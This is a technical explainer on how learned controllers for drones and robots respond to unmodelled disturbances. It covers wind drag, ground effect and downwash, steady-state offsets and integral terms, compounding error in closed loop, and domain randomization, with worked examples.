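# Learned Controllers Under Unmodelled Disturbances

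## Learned controllers, disturbances and distribution shift

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical system, such as a drone, a legged robot or a car, and has at least one part, usually a neural network, that was fitted to data. The data come from a simulator or from earlier runs of the machine, so they cover a limited range of situations. An unmodelled disturbance is a force or torque that the simulator or the model left out, such as that from a side wind, an extra payload or the downwash of another aircraft. Such a disturbance can make the controller's predictions or commands unreliable.

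Engineers can address distribution shift in several ways. They can randomize the simulator's physical parameters and disturbances for each training episode (domain randomization), or let the controller update an estimate, a model or its own policy from new measurements during operation (adaptation). They can run a detector that raises an alarm when incoming data differ too much from the training data, and keep a fallback controller ready to take over. They can also set operating limits, such as a maximum wind speed. The most detailed experiments on all of these methods use small drones in wind.

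### A drone that learned to hover in still air

Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, trained a small neural network to hold a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a fixed point. Their training simulator treated the drone as a point mass and contained no wind. They then ran the network in a more realistic simulator and added a constant push as a crude stand-in for steady wind. Without the push, the drone settled 0.128 m from its target, presumably because the two simulators' aerodynamics differed. With the push, the drone did not crash but settled farther from the target, at 0.328 m for a push of 0.5 m/s² along each of the three axes and 1.228 m for 2 m/s² along each axis.

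The state is the information needed to predict the drone's motion, here its position, orientation and velocity. The observation is what the controller receives from the sensors. In this experiment it equals the state, but on another drone it might be a camera image and a noisy satellite fix. The command specifies a total thrust and three target rotation rates for the body. The policy is the function that turns an observation into a command. It issues a command fifty times a second. After each command, the rotors, gravity and air move the drone, and the new state produces the next observation. The tracking error is the distance between where the drone is and where it should be. Papers often report it as a root-mean-square error (RMSE) over a flight.

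The drone settles away from the target because the policy's input holds only its present position, orientation and velocity, with no history. In still air, a level drone at rest on the target needs only enough thrust to cancel gravity, and training rewarded exactly that command there. In a steady wind, the same command lets the drone drift. The further it drifts, the more the policy tilts it back, until the tilt balances the wind. The observation then stops changing, so the command does too, and the drone stays where it is. The error grew nearly in proportion to the push, increasing to 3.7 times its size when the push was four times as strong.

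### What conventional controllers do with the same wind

A proportional-derivative (PD) controller also settles away from its target in a constant wind. It commands a force F = −K·e − D·v + mg, where e is the position error, v is the velocity, mg is the force that cancels gravity, and K and D are gains that an engineer tunes. When the drone is at rest in a constant wind force W, v is zero and the forces balance, so e = W/K. A larger K shrinks this offset, but it also amplifies sensor noise and can make the drone oscillate.

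A PID controller adds an integral term, which accumulates the error over time. The term can settle only when the error is zero and it alone cancels the wind. Goodarzi, Lee and Lee (2013), in *Geometric Nonlinear PID Control of a Quadrotor UAV on SE(3)*, proved that a controller of this type drives the tracking error to zero under an unknown force and torque. The proof requires a fixed disturbance and a ceiling on the integral term that exceeds the largest expected force, and both conditions matter outdoors. If a gust reverses before the integral term has unwound, the term pushes the wrong way.

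A geometric controller computes orientation error directly from the actual and desired rotation matrices, so it keeps working through almost any attitude. Many other controllers describe orientation by roll, pitch and yaw angles, which become ill-defined in certain attitudes. Some geometric controllers, such as Goodarzi and colleagues' version, include an integral term, but the one Huang (2026) tested in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* does not, so steady drag leaves it with a bias.

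That bias can be small. In Huang's simulations of a 0.83 kg racing drone in wind averaging 8 m/s, the geometric controller had an RMSE of 0.14 to 0.16 m and never crashed, while the learned policies had an RMSE of 0.29 to 0.33 m. A PID controller crashed in every windy episode, but Huang had carried its gains over from a 27 g drone, so the result is weak evidence about PID control in general. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli et al., 2025) compared carefully tuned controllers on a drone with a fixed arm and found that geometric control had lower steady error, while reinforcement learning handled fast changes better.

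The choice of baseline can therefore decide a result. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Tasim and Sun, 2026) reports 48% less horizontal tracking error for its learned controller than for a PD baseline. Because the baseline has no integral term, it inherently has an offset in steady wind, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain an ordinary PID controller would have matched.

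### Where the learning sits

The whole policy in Pan and colleagues' drone is learned. Huang's policies are also fully learned, using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network over repeated simulated trials to increase a reward. When such a policy is wrong, the command itself is wrong, and nothing inside the controller shows the error. The network outputs thrust and rotation rates but makes no prediction that could be checked against what happens next.

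Learning can instead supply the dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and command. A conventional controller then tries out candidate commands on this model and picks the best. Engineers often keep the textbook equations of motion and fit only the remainder. Pan and colleagues define that remainder as the measured acceleration minus the acceleration the equations give, and they fit it during flight. If the model is wrong, a command that works well on the model may work poorly on the real system. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly wear until its learned model becomes dangerously inaccurate. This kind of error shows up in the prediction residual, which is the gap between the predicted next state and the one measured at each step.

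A learned disturbance estimator infers the wind or force and passes its estimate to the rest of the controller. A hovering drone must tilt into the wind to stay in place, so its attitude and motor commands carry information about the wind. Tasim and Sun's network uses the last six seconds of these signals from a simulated 2.59 kg drone to estimate the north and east components of the mean wind, with an error of about 0.40 m/s in wind regimes absent from its training. A wrong estimate makes a sound policy tilt the drone against wind that is not there. It is also harder to detect than a wrong dynamics model, because the drone has no airflow sensor to measure the true wind.

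### Three kinds of shift

A learned component's training conditions are the range of states, commands and dynamics that its training data covered. Distribution shift is any difference between those conditions and the ones it operates in. For a controller, it helps to separate three kinds of shift.

A **shift in the dynamics** means that the same state s and command a lead to a different next state s′, so p(s′ | s, a) has changed. Wind changes the dynamics directly. At 50 steps a second, a push of 2 m/s² adds 0.04 m/s to the velocity at each step. The error in any one prediction is small, but it has the same sign every time and, if uncorrected, adds up to 2 m/s after one second.

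A **shift in the states visited** means the system spends its time in situations that were rare or absent in training. Under the larger of Pan and colleagues' pushes, a drone must lean by about 20 degrees to hover in place. In still air, a lean like that always comes with sideways acceleration, so a steady lean at zero speed is a new combination. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from driving. Good drivers go fast on an empty road and slowly on a crowded one, so a change in traffic also changes the speeds that a learned driver should encounter.

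A **shift in the observations** means that the same state produces different sensor readings, a change in p(o | s). An accelerometer registers drag and every other force except gravity, so two drones with identical position, attitude and velocity give different readings if only one of them is in wind. A barometric altimeter infers height from air pressure, which gusts disturb. How much this matters depends on the sensors. In Pan and colleagues' real flights in front of a fan, external cameras tracked the drone, so the wind could do little to corrupt its observations.

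This list includes the visited states because someone judging a learned component needs that category. The component's accuracy depends on its inputs, whatever produced them. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, would object to including them. They count five sources of shift: the starting state, the observation mechanism, the dynamics, the reward, and the way hardware or software executes the policy. They treat later changes in the visited states as a consequence of one of these or of further learning, which is right as an account of causes.

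Unfamiliar states and changed dynamics also call for different remedies. For a dynamics model, unfamiliar states are a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct output stays the same. The old data are still correct, and the model needs more data from the new region. Changed dynamics are a concept shift, in which the relation itself changes, so training on more still-air data would only fit the model more closely to the wrong relation. The distinction depends on what the state includes. If it includes the wind velocity, the physics never changes, and windy conditions are just a region of the state space that the training data missed. This is why adding a good wind estimate to the policy's input can make a hard problem easier, provided that training covered the wind.

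Robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of robustness to others. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed benchmark results for a simulated running robot. Random noise on the robot's observations cut its score by 84%, while noise of the same standard deviation on its commands, which amounts to a change in dynamics, cut it by 34%. Noise of the same standard deviation may not be equally severe in both places, so these results don't show that observation noise is generally more harmful.

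The kinds are harder to tell apart in operation than to define. For example, a constant tilt error in a drone's attitude sensor pushes the drone sideways much as a steady wind does. Wibowo and colleagues construct a clearer case, in which a robot first starts on the left 70% of the time and has a normal camera, then later starts on the left 30% of the time and has a mirrored one. The image shows "left" in 70% of starts in both periods, so the change can't be detected from the images alone until the robot moves. They leave identifying an unknown source as an open problem.

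### Commands that choose the data

A learned controller's actions affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier can mislabel one photograph without affecting which comes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this dependence violates the usual statistical assumption that data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A controller's test score on recorded data can therefore be badly misleading about how it will perform in operation.

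Suppose a classifier and a drone's control policy each err once in a thousand decisions on familiar data. Over 500 images, the classifier makes half a mistake on average. The policy issues 50 commands a second, so it makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. In the worst case, its first mistake takes the drone into states that training never covered, and every later command is also wrong. The expected number of wrong commands is then about 107. As long as errors are rare, the classifier's expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the policy's worst case grows with roughly the square of that number. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same effect in policies that imitate an expert, under the name "compounding errors".

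Feedback can also push the system back towards familiar states if the controller is stable. Pan and colleagues' drone was displaced by a wind it had not been trained for, but it came to rest instead of spiralling away. The designer has some influence over whether the system stays near familiar states. Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data, which keeps its learned model within the region where it is accurate. They add that operating conditions persist for long periods. Training may mix every kind of weather, but a single trip usually has one kind, so a model that performs poorly in that weather will do so for the whole trip.

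### New conditions, wrong models and failures

Reports of learned systems in unfamiliar conditions often conflate three questions: whether the conditions are new compared with the training data, whether the model is wrong (its prediction, or the policy's command, is far from the correct one), and whether the system will fail by the task's standard. Any of the three can have a different answer from the others.

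In Huang's experiments, whether the wind was new to a policy did not determine how often it crashed. On the heavier of two drones, a policy trained only in still air crashed in 3 of 50 calm episodes (6%), 4 of 50 in simulated turbulence at 8 m/s (8%), and 5 of 50 in a more detailed simulation of the atmosphere (10%). These are too few crashes to tell the rates apart. On the 27 g drone, a still-air policy crashed in 36% of episodes in the same turbulence. The wind was equally new to both policies, but it accelerated the light drone by about 8 m/s² and the heavy one by 0.5 m/s². For its weight, the light drone also had less control authority (the largest corrective force its actuators can supply).

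Robots that handle objects show the same pattern. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, tested a learned policy on simulated manipulation tasks. It succeeded in about 94% of trials under the original conditions and about 85% under changed lighting. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that recent imitation policies often cope with brief, mild departures from their training data.

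A model can also be wrong about inputs that lie within its intended conditions of use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector that fails to learn a particular sign within those conditions because its developers tuned training for the best overall score.

A wrong model also doesn't always make the system fail. The equations behind a PID controller may leave out wind, which makes their predictions wrong on a windy day, but the integral term still holds the drone on its target. Sinha and colleagues give a similar example from perception, where missing a distant bird matters less than missing a nearby tree. Whether an error counts as failure depends on the task, since the 0.328 m offset reported by Pan and colleagues would go unnoticed over a field but could wreck the drone in a doorway.

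Correctly detecting whether a situation is novel does not determine the controller's next command. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026), which studies controllers that use camera images, observes that a large distance from the training data does not indicate which part of the command should change, in which direction or by how much.

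## Working out how wind and other forces reach the controller

An engineer can estimate most of a wind's effect on a drone before the first flight. The speed of the air relative to the drone determines the drag force and torque. Dividing the force by the drone's mass gives the acceleration the drone must cancel, which determines how far it must lean. The difference between that lean and the maximum allowed is the control authority left for gusts and steering.

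A policy can also fail while it still has control authority left. In Huang's simulations of the racing drone, total thrust never reached its maximum in any of the learned policies' 6,750 test episodes, yet some of those policies crashed in up to 14% of episodes at a given wind setting. The calculation therefore has to include the commands that the policy gives in the states the force produces, as well as the actuators.

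### From airflow to force

Drag depends on the relative wind, which is the drone's velocity minus the wind's velocity. A drone flying at 8 m/s meets air at 20 m/s when it flies into a 12 m/s wind and at 4 m/s when it flies with that wind. Hovering in a 12 m/s wind produces the same drag as flying at 12 m/s through still air. Training data from fast flight in still air therefore include the forces of a strong wind, but paired with different velocity readings.

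The usual formula for drag on the body is F = ½ρAv², where ρ is the air density, v is the relative wind speed, and A is the drag area, which is the frontal area multiplied by a coefficient for the shape. Doubling the relative wind speed quadruples the drag.

Rotors add a drag proportional to wind speed. In wind of speed v, a rotor blade moving at speed b meets air at b + v on the side where it moves into the wind and at b − v on the side where it moves with the wind. The drag on each side is proportional to the square of its airspeed, and the two drags point in opposite directions. The net force is therefore proportional to (b + v)² − (b − v)² = 4bv, which is linear in both wind speed and rotor speed.

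Many controllers and simulators use only this linear drag. *Differential Flatness of Quadrotor Dynamics Subject to Rotor Drag* (2017) gives it a separate coefficient along each axis of the drone's body, and shows that a controller can still calculate the required attitude and thrust directly from the desired trajectory. *Learning to Fly* (Panerati, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced gym-pybullet-drones, the open-source simulator that Huang later used. Its drag force is D = −k(Σω)v, where k is a matrix of measured coefficients, Σω is the sum of the rotor speeds, and v is the drone's velocity. This formula assumes still air, so Huang added wind by replacing v with the relative wind, and left the rest of the vehicle model unchanged.

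The choice between the two laws matters most in winds stronger than any the engineer has measured. Suppose the engineer measures drag at 6 m/s and fits each law to that one value. At 18 m/s, the linear law gives three times the measured force and the quadratic law gives nine times. If body drag dominates on the real drone, a policy trained with the linear law would face about three times the force it had trained for.

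Air flowing along the rotor axis also changes the thrust. *WAND* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the nominal thrust by a factor that falls when air comes down onto the rotors and rises when it comes from below. A drone leaning into a horizontal wind turns the tops of its rotors towards the wind, so in this model it loses some thrust while needing more to support its weight at an angle.

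Drag also twists the drone if it acts away from the centre of mass. The survey *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) assigns a horizontal force to each rotor and derives a net force and a torque from these forces. Tang and colleagues omit the torque because they estimate only the force on the drone as a whole.

### A worked example

Tasim and Sun's simulated drone has a mass of 2.59 kg and a drag area of 0.038 m² in horizontal wind. At an air density of 1.225 kg/m³, a 12 m/s wind exerts a force of ½ × 1.225 × 0.038 × 12², or about 3.4 N. This force accelerates the drone at 1.3 m/s², enough to carry it about 0.6 m downwind in the first second if the controller doesn't correct for it.

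To stay in place, the drone leans until the horizontal part of its thrust equals the drag while the vertical part still equals its weight. The tangent of the lean angle is the drag acceleration divided by gravity, or 1.3/9.81, so the angle is 7.5 degrees. The conventional controller in Tasim and Sun's simulator never commands a lean of more than 35 degrees, which limits the horizontal acceleration to 6.9 m/s².

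| Relative wind | Drag force | Acceleration | Lean needed | Acceleration left before the 35° limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 1.5 N | 0.6 m/s² | 3.4° | 6.3 m/s² |
| 12 m/s | 3.4 N | 1.3 m/s² | 7.5° | 5.6 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 9.3 N | 3.6 m/s² | 20.1° | 3.3 m/s² |
| 24 m/s | 13.4 N | 5.2 m/s² | 27.8° | 1.7 m/s² |
| 28 m/s | 18.2 N | 7.0 m/s² | 35.7° | none |

The drone reaches its limit, a 35-degree lean, at a relative wind just under 28 m/s. A stronger wind would not necessarily crash it. In a steady 32 m/s wind, it would stay at that angle and drift downwind at about 4 m/s, which brings the relative wind down to just under 28 m/s. Supporting the drone's weight at 35 degrees takes 1.22 times the hover thrust and the simulator allows 2.5 times, so thrust is not the constraint.

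A gust also adds more drag when the wind is already strong. An extra 3 m/s adds 1.9 N of drag in a 12 m/s wind and 3.0 N in a 20 m/s wind.

A real drone of this shape would probably reach its limit in less wind. The calculation keeps the drag area constant, but a leaning drone exposes its top to the wind. Tasim and Sun give a drag area of 0.10 m² for vertical airflow. The calculation also leaves out the loss of thrust in Tang and colleagues' model and the time the drone takes to lean.

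Torque uses much less of the control authority. If the whole 3.4 N acted 3 cm above the centre of mass, the torque would be about 0.1 N·m. Without correction, that would pitch this drone by about 35 degrees in the first second. A thrust difference of roughly half a newton between the front and rear rotors, about 2% of the drone's 25 N weight, would cancel it.

The lean also changes a learned model's inputs. In *Methods for Robust Learning-Based Control*, O'Connell (2023) found that the distribution of a drone's pitch angles in a wind tunnel shifted with wind speed. A change in wind can therefore give a model that takes attitude as an input both unfamiliar inputs and a different force to predict.

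### Ground effect and Neural-Lander

Near the ground, a rotor produces more thrust at the same speed because the surface obstructs the air the rotor pushes down. A classical formula for this ground effect multiplies the thrust of a single rotor by 1/(1 − (r/4z)²), where r is the rotor's radius and z is its height. Thrust increases by 1.6% at a height of two radii, 7% at one radius and 33% at half a radius. Panerati and colleagues use the first term of the same formula in their simulator, with a constant fitted to measurements from a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone.

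The formula assumes steady airflow, but the air around a landing drone keeps changing, and engineers have to tune an extra constant for drones with several rotors. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) replaced the formula with a neural network, in an early demonstration of a learned aerodynamic model inside a drone's control loop.

A pilot flew the researchers' 1.47 kg drone for just under six minutes, first at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m and then in random motions. To find the unexplained aerodynamic force at each moment, the researchers multiplied the drone's mass by its measured acceleration, then subtracted gravity and the thrust that a simple model predicted from the rotor speeds. They trained the network to predict this force from height, velocity, attitude and rotor commands. In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it would otherwise request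 from the rotors.

With the same controller but no network, the extra lift stopped the drone 0.13 m above the ground. With the network, the drone landed, and its sideways drift fell by as much as 90%. Shi and colleagues also tried an integral term in place of the network. It could cancel a steady error at a fixed point, but it was sensitive to the choice of gain, especially when the drone was following a moving target.

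Shi and colleagues also proved that the tracking error shrinks to at most ε/(Λ(K − Lρ)), in simplified form. Λ and K are controller gains, and ρ limits how much the command changes from one step to the next. L is the steepest slope of the network's output with respect to its input, and ε is the network's largest prediction error over the permitted states and commands. A larger L raises the limit on the error, so they scaled the weights of every layer to keep L below a chosen value, a technique called spectral normalization. Without it, the network sometimes produced unexpected outputs that crashed the drone.

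The proof assumes a value for ε, but that value cannot be estimated from the training data for conditions the data do not include. The network was trained without a separate source of wind, so most of the wind force would appear as prediction error and add almost directly to ε. The limit on the tracking error would rise in proportion.

A later test in the same work shows how the choice of inputs limits what such a model can predict. The drone had to follow an ellipse that lay partly over a table, and the ground effect changes abruptly at the table's edge. The original network did not take horizontal position as an input, so it could not represent the table. Shi and colleagues collected new data around the table and trained another network that included position, which cut the height error from 0.153 m to 0.027 m. If someone moved the table, this network would still predict extra lift where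 the table used to be.

### Downwash from nearby aircraft

A drone flying below another sits in the air that the upper drone's rotors push down. Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer (2025), in *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems*, measured this downwash with two Crazyflies mounted on force sensors. With one drone 13 cm directly above the other, the lower drone's thrust fell to 65% of its hover value, while the upper one kept 90%. To stay up, the lower drone would need to command about 1.5 times its normal thrust. Huang's model of a similar drone has a maximum thrust of 2.25 times its weight. In this downwash, that maximum would deliver only about 1.46 times the weight, so the spare thrust would fall from 1.25 times the weight to about 0.46. The loss largely faded once the drones were about 62 cm apart vertically or 10 cm apart horizontally.

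The pitching torque peaked when the upper drone was offset by 6.5 cm and its downwash struck the rotors on only one side of the lower drone. The loss of thrust was smaller at this offset. A drone crossing beneath another would therefore tip one way, lose lift, and then tip the other way.

Simulators capture only part of the effect of downwash. Panerati and colleagues model it as a single loss of lift, applied at the centre of mass, that falls with the square of the vertical distance. Training with that model therefore never exposes a policy to the torque. *Scalable Distributed Nonlinear Control Under Flatness-Preserving Coupling* (2025) includes a torque, but calculates it only from the drag on the lower drone's frame and neglects the change in its rotors' thrust. With more aircraft, even a good model of one pair may not be enough. Gielis, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Aggregate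 Downwash Forces for Dense Multirotor Flight*, measured the forces from two drones flying near a third and found that they combined in a strongly nonlinear way.

Whether a force counts as unmodelled can depend on a setting in the training script. In the simulator *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), ground effect, rotor drag and downwash are separate options that a user can combine or leave out. Anyone judging a policy trained in such a simulator needs to know which options were on.

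### Why a steady force leaves a steady error

Wind can push in one direction for minutes. A policy with no memory, such as the one on Pan and colleagues' drone, can generally counteract such a force only while some tracking error remains.

The size of that error depends on the gain. Tasim and Sun's conventional controller has a horizontal position gain of 5 and no integral term. If the gain is in m/s² of acceleration per metre of error, as is common in such controllers, the drone in the worked example would settle 0.26 m off target in a 12 m/s wind and 0.72 m off in a 20 m/s wind.

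Learned policies can also settle off target without any disturbance. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, attribute such errors to the network's imperfect approximation of the best policy and to limited training time. The reward can also contribute. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a simulated car to keep a set distance behind another. With a penalty on the squared error, the car settled 0.27 m from the correct distance. They had divided errors by 15 m before squaring them, so an error of 0.27 m added only about 0.0003 to the penalty, before weighting, and removing it would have improved the reward very little.

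Penalizing the absolute error instead reduced the offset to about 0.003 m but caused abrupt changes in acceleration. Wang and colleagues kept the squared penalty and added another on the error accumulated over time, which brought the offset below 0.01 m with smoother driving. The added penalty changes only the training, so the finished policy still has no memory. The car in front also drove at constant speed, with no outside force on either car. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the same reward to remove an offset caused by wind.

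Weber and colleagues put the memory into the controller. They doubled the number of outputs of the policy network. Half of the outputs go directly to the actuators, as usual, and the other half go to a running sum, which the controller adds to the command:

command = direct output + T × (sum of all integral outputs so far)

When the system settles, the integral output must be zero, because otherwise the command would keep changing. The sum can stay at whatever value cancels the disturbance. The network learns when to add to the sum and when to stop. If the command exceeds the actuator's range, the controller reduces the sum to keep it from growing while further growth would have no effect.

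They report that the method reduced steady-state error by up to 52% in simulations of a power grid and an electric motor. In the power-grid task, the average penalty at steady load fell from 0.0528 to 0.0273, about the same as the 0.0276 of a tuned conventional controller with an integral term. Some error can remain because the network may learn to stop adding to the sum slightly too early or too late.

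Weber and colleagues trained 550 policies of each kind for each task, and those with the running sum learned more slowly and varied more in quality. In the motor task, the best policy used the running sum, but the median policy was slightly better without it. These figures come from electrical systems, so the gain on a drone could be much larger or smaller.

### An offset that appeared only in flight

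Giving a policy the integral of the error may not be enough to prevent a consistent offset in real flight. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, trained a policy in simulation to hold a small fixed-wing aircraft at commanded roll and pitch angles. Its inputs included the ten most recent measurements and the integral of the error. The simulated conditions included turbulence, steady winds of up to 15 m/s, and aircraft properties that changed between episodes. The policy had no consistent offset in simulation, but in flight tests it held the aircraft consistently off the commanded angles, even on a day with almost no wind.

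The accumulated error decayed by 1% at each step, so under a constant error e it settled at 100e. At rest, this has the same effect as a larger gain on the present error. It can reduce the offset caused by a constant force but cannot eliminate it.

Bøhn and colleagues tried a sum that faded more slowly and one that did not fade at all. They also moved the integration outside the network, changed the reward, and trained with disturbances added to the commands. Some of these changes reduced the offset, but none eliminated it.

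They suggest that the policy had overfitted to the simulator. Errors were larger in flight, and the network used the tanh function, whose output flattens for large inputs. Once it flattens, a growing integral has almost no further effect on the command. They did not test this possible cause separately, but their measurements showed that the simulator's aerodynamics differed from the real aircraft's, particularly in the pitching torque, so the aircraft may well have faced a steady torque that was missing from training.

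Bøhn and colleagues removed the error without retraining by estimating the offset and adding it to the commanded angle. If the aircraft settles two degrees too low, for example, the operator can ask for two degrees more. An outer control loop with an integral term could make this correction automatically. The aircraft's standard guidance system already compensated for much of the effect, and the aircraft completed its planned route despite the offset.

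In the same tests, the aircraft rolled more slowly to the left than to the right because the simulator had overestimated the propeller's torque and the policy had learned to counteract it. Bøhn and colleagues trained another policy without that torque, and its roll response was more symmetric in a brief flight.

### How a slightly stronger force can cause a runaway

An offset usually grows gradually with the force. A policy that flattens out beyond its training range can also fail abruptly, as a system with a single number for its state shows:

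next x = 1.1x + u + d

Here x is the distance from the target, u is the command and d is a constant disturbance. With no command or disturbance, x grows by 10% a step. Suppose training covered x from −1 to 1, where the policy learned u = −0.6x. Its command is −0.6 for all x above 1 and +0.6 for all x below −1.

Within the training range, the policy turns the equation into next x = 0.5x + d, so x settles at 2d. Starting from zero with d = 0.4, x goes to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and settles at 0.8. With d = 0.6, x goes to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05, which is outside the training range. From then on, the command of −0.6 exactly cancels the disturbance, which leaves next x = 1.1x, so x grows by 10% a step without limit.

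The boundary is d = 0.5. At d = 0.49, the system settles at 0.98 and appears stable, with an offset that has grown in exact proportion to the disturbance, but at d = 0.51 it diverges. Someone who tested only up to d = 0.49 could not predict this without knowing where the training range ended.

A steady disturbance also reduces the size of the temporary knock from which the system can recover. In calm conditions, x returns to the target from anywhere below 6, but with d = 0.4 it returns only from below 2, because above that the natural growth exceeds what the constant command can remove. A single gust can therefore cause a runaway even if the average wind is well below the boundary.

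An actuator limited to 0.6 would produce the same numbers but require a different remedy. If the policy causes the plateau, better training can raise the boundary, since with u = −0.6x continued beyond the training range, the system would settle at x = 1.2 when d = 0.6. If the actuator causes it, no policy can bring the system back from any x above zero when d = 0.6, because the largest command only cancels the disturbance and x keeps growing. Calculating the control authority, as in the worked example, helps to tell these cases apart.

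The example leaves out a drone's many state variables, sensor noise and delays. Real networks also extrapolate in various ways. Those built from tanh functions tend to flatten out, while those built from ReLU functions continue along straight lines far from the data, with slopes that the data do little to determine. The command may remain adequate, or it may push the wrong way. The outcome also depends on the drone's natural behaviour. If the factor in the example were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the system would be stable on its own, and the same plateau would make the offset grow faster beyond the training range without causing a runaway.

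### Compounding error in closed loop

Researchers have studied this kind of growth in general in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's commands. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes on-expert error from trajectory error. On-expert error is how far the policy's commands differ from the expert's in states the expert visits. Trajectory error is how far the system departs from the expert's path when the policy is in control. Errors compound exponentially when the ratio of trajectory error to on-expert error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

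The one-line system is an extreme case. Suppose the expert applies u = −0.6x everywhere but is recorded only for x between −1 and 1. The policy copies the expert perfectly in that range, so its error on the recorded states is zero. With d = 0.6, the state settles at 1.2 under the expert, which is outside the recorded range, but diverges under the policy.

This is worse than the quadratic growth that Ross and colleagues derived. They counted wrong decisions, which cannot outnumber the steps, whereas the distance from the target has no such limit.

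*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that exponential growth is unavoidable in general when the system may be unstable on its own. It also proves that such growth can occur with any learning method limited to smooth policies with a simple form of randomness, even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Changing the factor in the one-line system to 0.9 shows how a policy can destabilize a stable system. Left alone, x now shrinks, but if the policy extrapolates to u = +0.3x outside its training range, x grows by 20% a step there.

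These worst-case results prove that some tasks produce exponential growth. Not every task does, since Pan and colleagues' drone came to rest in a wind that was absent from its training. The theorems also concern departures that begin with the policy's own errors, but wind can push the system out of its training range even when the policy has copied the expert perfectly.

Action chunking is one of two remedies named in the title of *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection*. The policy issues several commands at a time, and the system carries them out before taking a new observation. This gives the policy fewer chances to react badly to its own errors, but delays any response to a gust. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.16 seconds. In that time, a sudden 12 m/s wind would add about 0.2 m/s to the velocity of the 2.59 kg drone.

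Exploratory data collection records the expert in states away from its usual path, so the policy has examples of returning from them. In the one-line system, extending the training range from 1 to 2 would raise the largest disturbance the policy can hold against from 0.5 to 1.0, provided the actuator can supply the larger command.

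## Choosing which disturbances to train on

A policy learns only from the forces its simulator produces, so an engineer must choose which winds, pushes and modelling errors to include. The usual method is domain randomization, in which before each episode the training program redraws the drone's physical parameters, its sensor noise and the forces acting on it. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to raise its average reward over all the draws.

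### Ranges and averages

*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies thrust and inertia by up to 10% from nominal during training, adds noise to the observations, and applies a random force of up to 10% of the drone's weight and a small random torque. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), which trains drones to fly through gaps, uses random pushes that last a third of a second and reach 2 m/s² along one axis and 1 m/s² along the other two. Each push adds at most 0.67 m/s to the velocity along any axis, so the policy gets little practice at holding position in a wind that lasts for minutes.

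The same range of forces also covers very different winds on different drones. A force equal to 10% of a drone's weight accelerates it at about 1 m/s², whatever its mass. A 10 m/s wind produces that much drag on Tasim and Sun's 2.59 kg drone, but a wind of only about 1 m/s does so on the 27 g drone in Huang's simulations.

*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) states the objective for linear systems:

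J(K) = average of C(K, θ) over θ drawn from D

Here K is the controller, θ is one draw of the parameters, D is the distribution the engineer chose, and C is the cost of running K on a system with those parameters. Each condition counts in proportion to how often the program draws it. Suppose one controller earns a reward of 100 in 98% of draws but crashes and earns nothing in the 2% with the strongest wind. Its average reward is 98, so training selects it over a controller that earns 90 in every wind.

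In the linear problem, the average is less forgiving. The cost runs over unlimited time, so it becomes infinite if the controller fails to stabilize even a small fraction of the sampled systems. A single controller must therefore stabilize all of them, which may be impossible if the range is too wide. The one-line system from the previous section shows why, if the effect of the command varies by a factor b:

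next x = 1.1x + bu, with u = −kx

The state shrinks only if k lies between 0.1/b and 2.1/b. If b is always 1, the best gain is k = 1.1, which returns x to zero in one step. If b can be anything from 0.5 to 2, k must lie between 0.2 and 1.05, which rules out 1.1. If b can range from 0.1 to 2.2, k would have to be both above 1 and below 0.95, so no fixed gain works.

### Models of wind

The simplest model is a constant wind in a random direction. Tang and colleagues draw its speed from between 7.5 and 15 m/s. In other episodes they use pulses that last two to eight seconds and arrive every five seconds on average, or a sum of eight sine waves with periods of about 4 to 13 seconds. They call the sum turbulent wind, although it contains no fast gusts. A policy trained on these winds but given no estimate of the disturbance still tended to succeed less often as the test wind got stronger. Tang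 and colleagues point out that the same observation can require different commands in different winds.

If a controller has several learned parts, the range of training disturbances has to suit each of them. Tang and colleagues trained their disturbance estimator on winds of up to 7.5 m/s, but the constant winds used to train the policy started at that speed. Tasim and Sun avoided such a mismatch. For level flight, they drew mean winds of 3 to 12 m/s and set the turbulence intensity, which is the standard deviation of the wind speed divided by its mean, between 5% and 25%. For climbs to 600 m, they chose the mean wind and its rate of increase with height together so that the wind at the top stayed within the estimator's training range.

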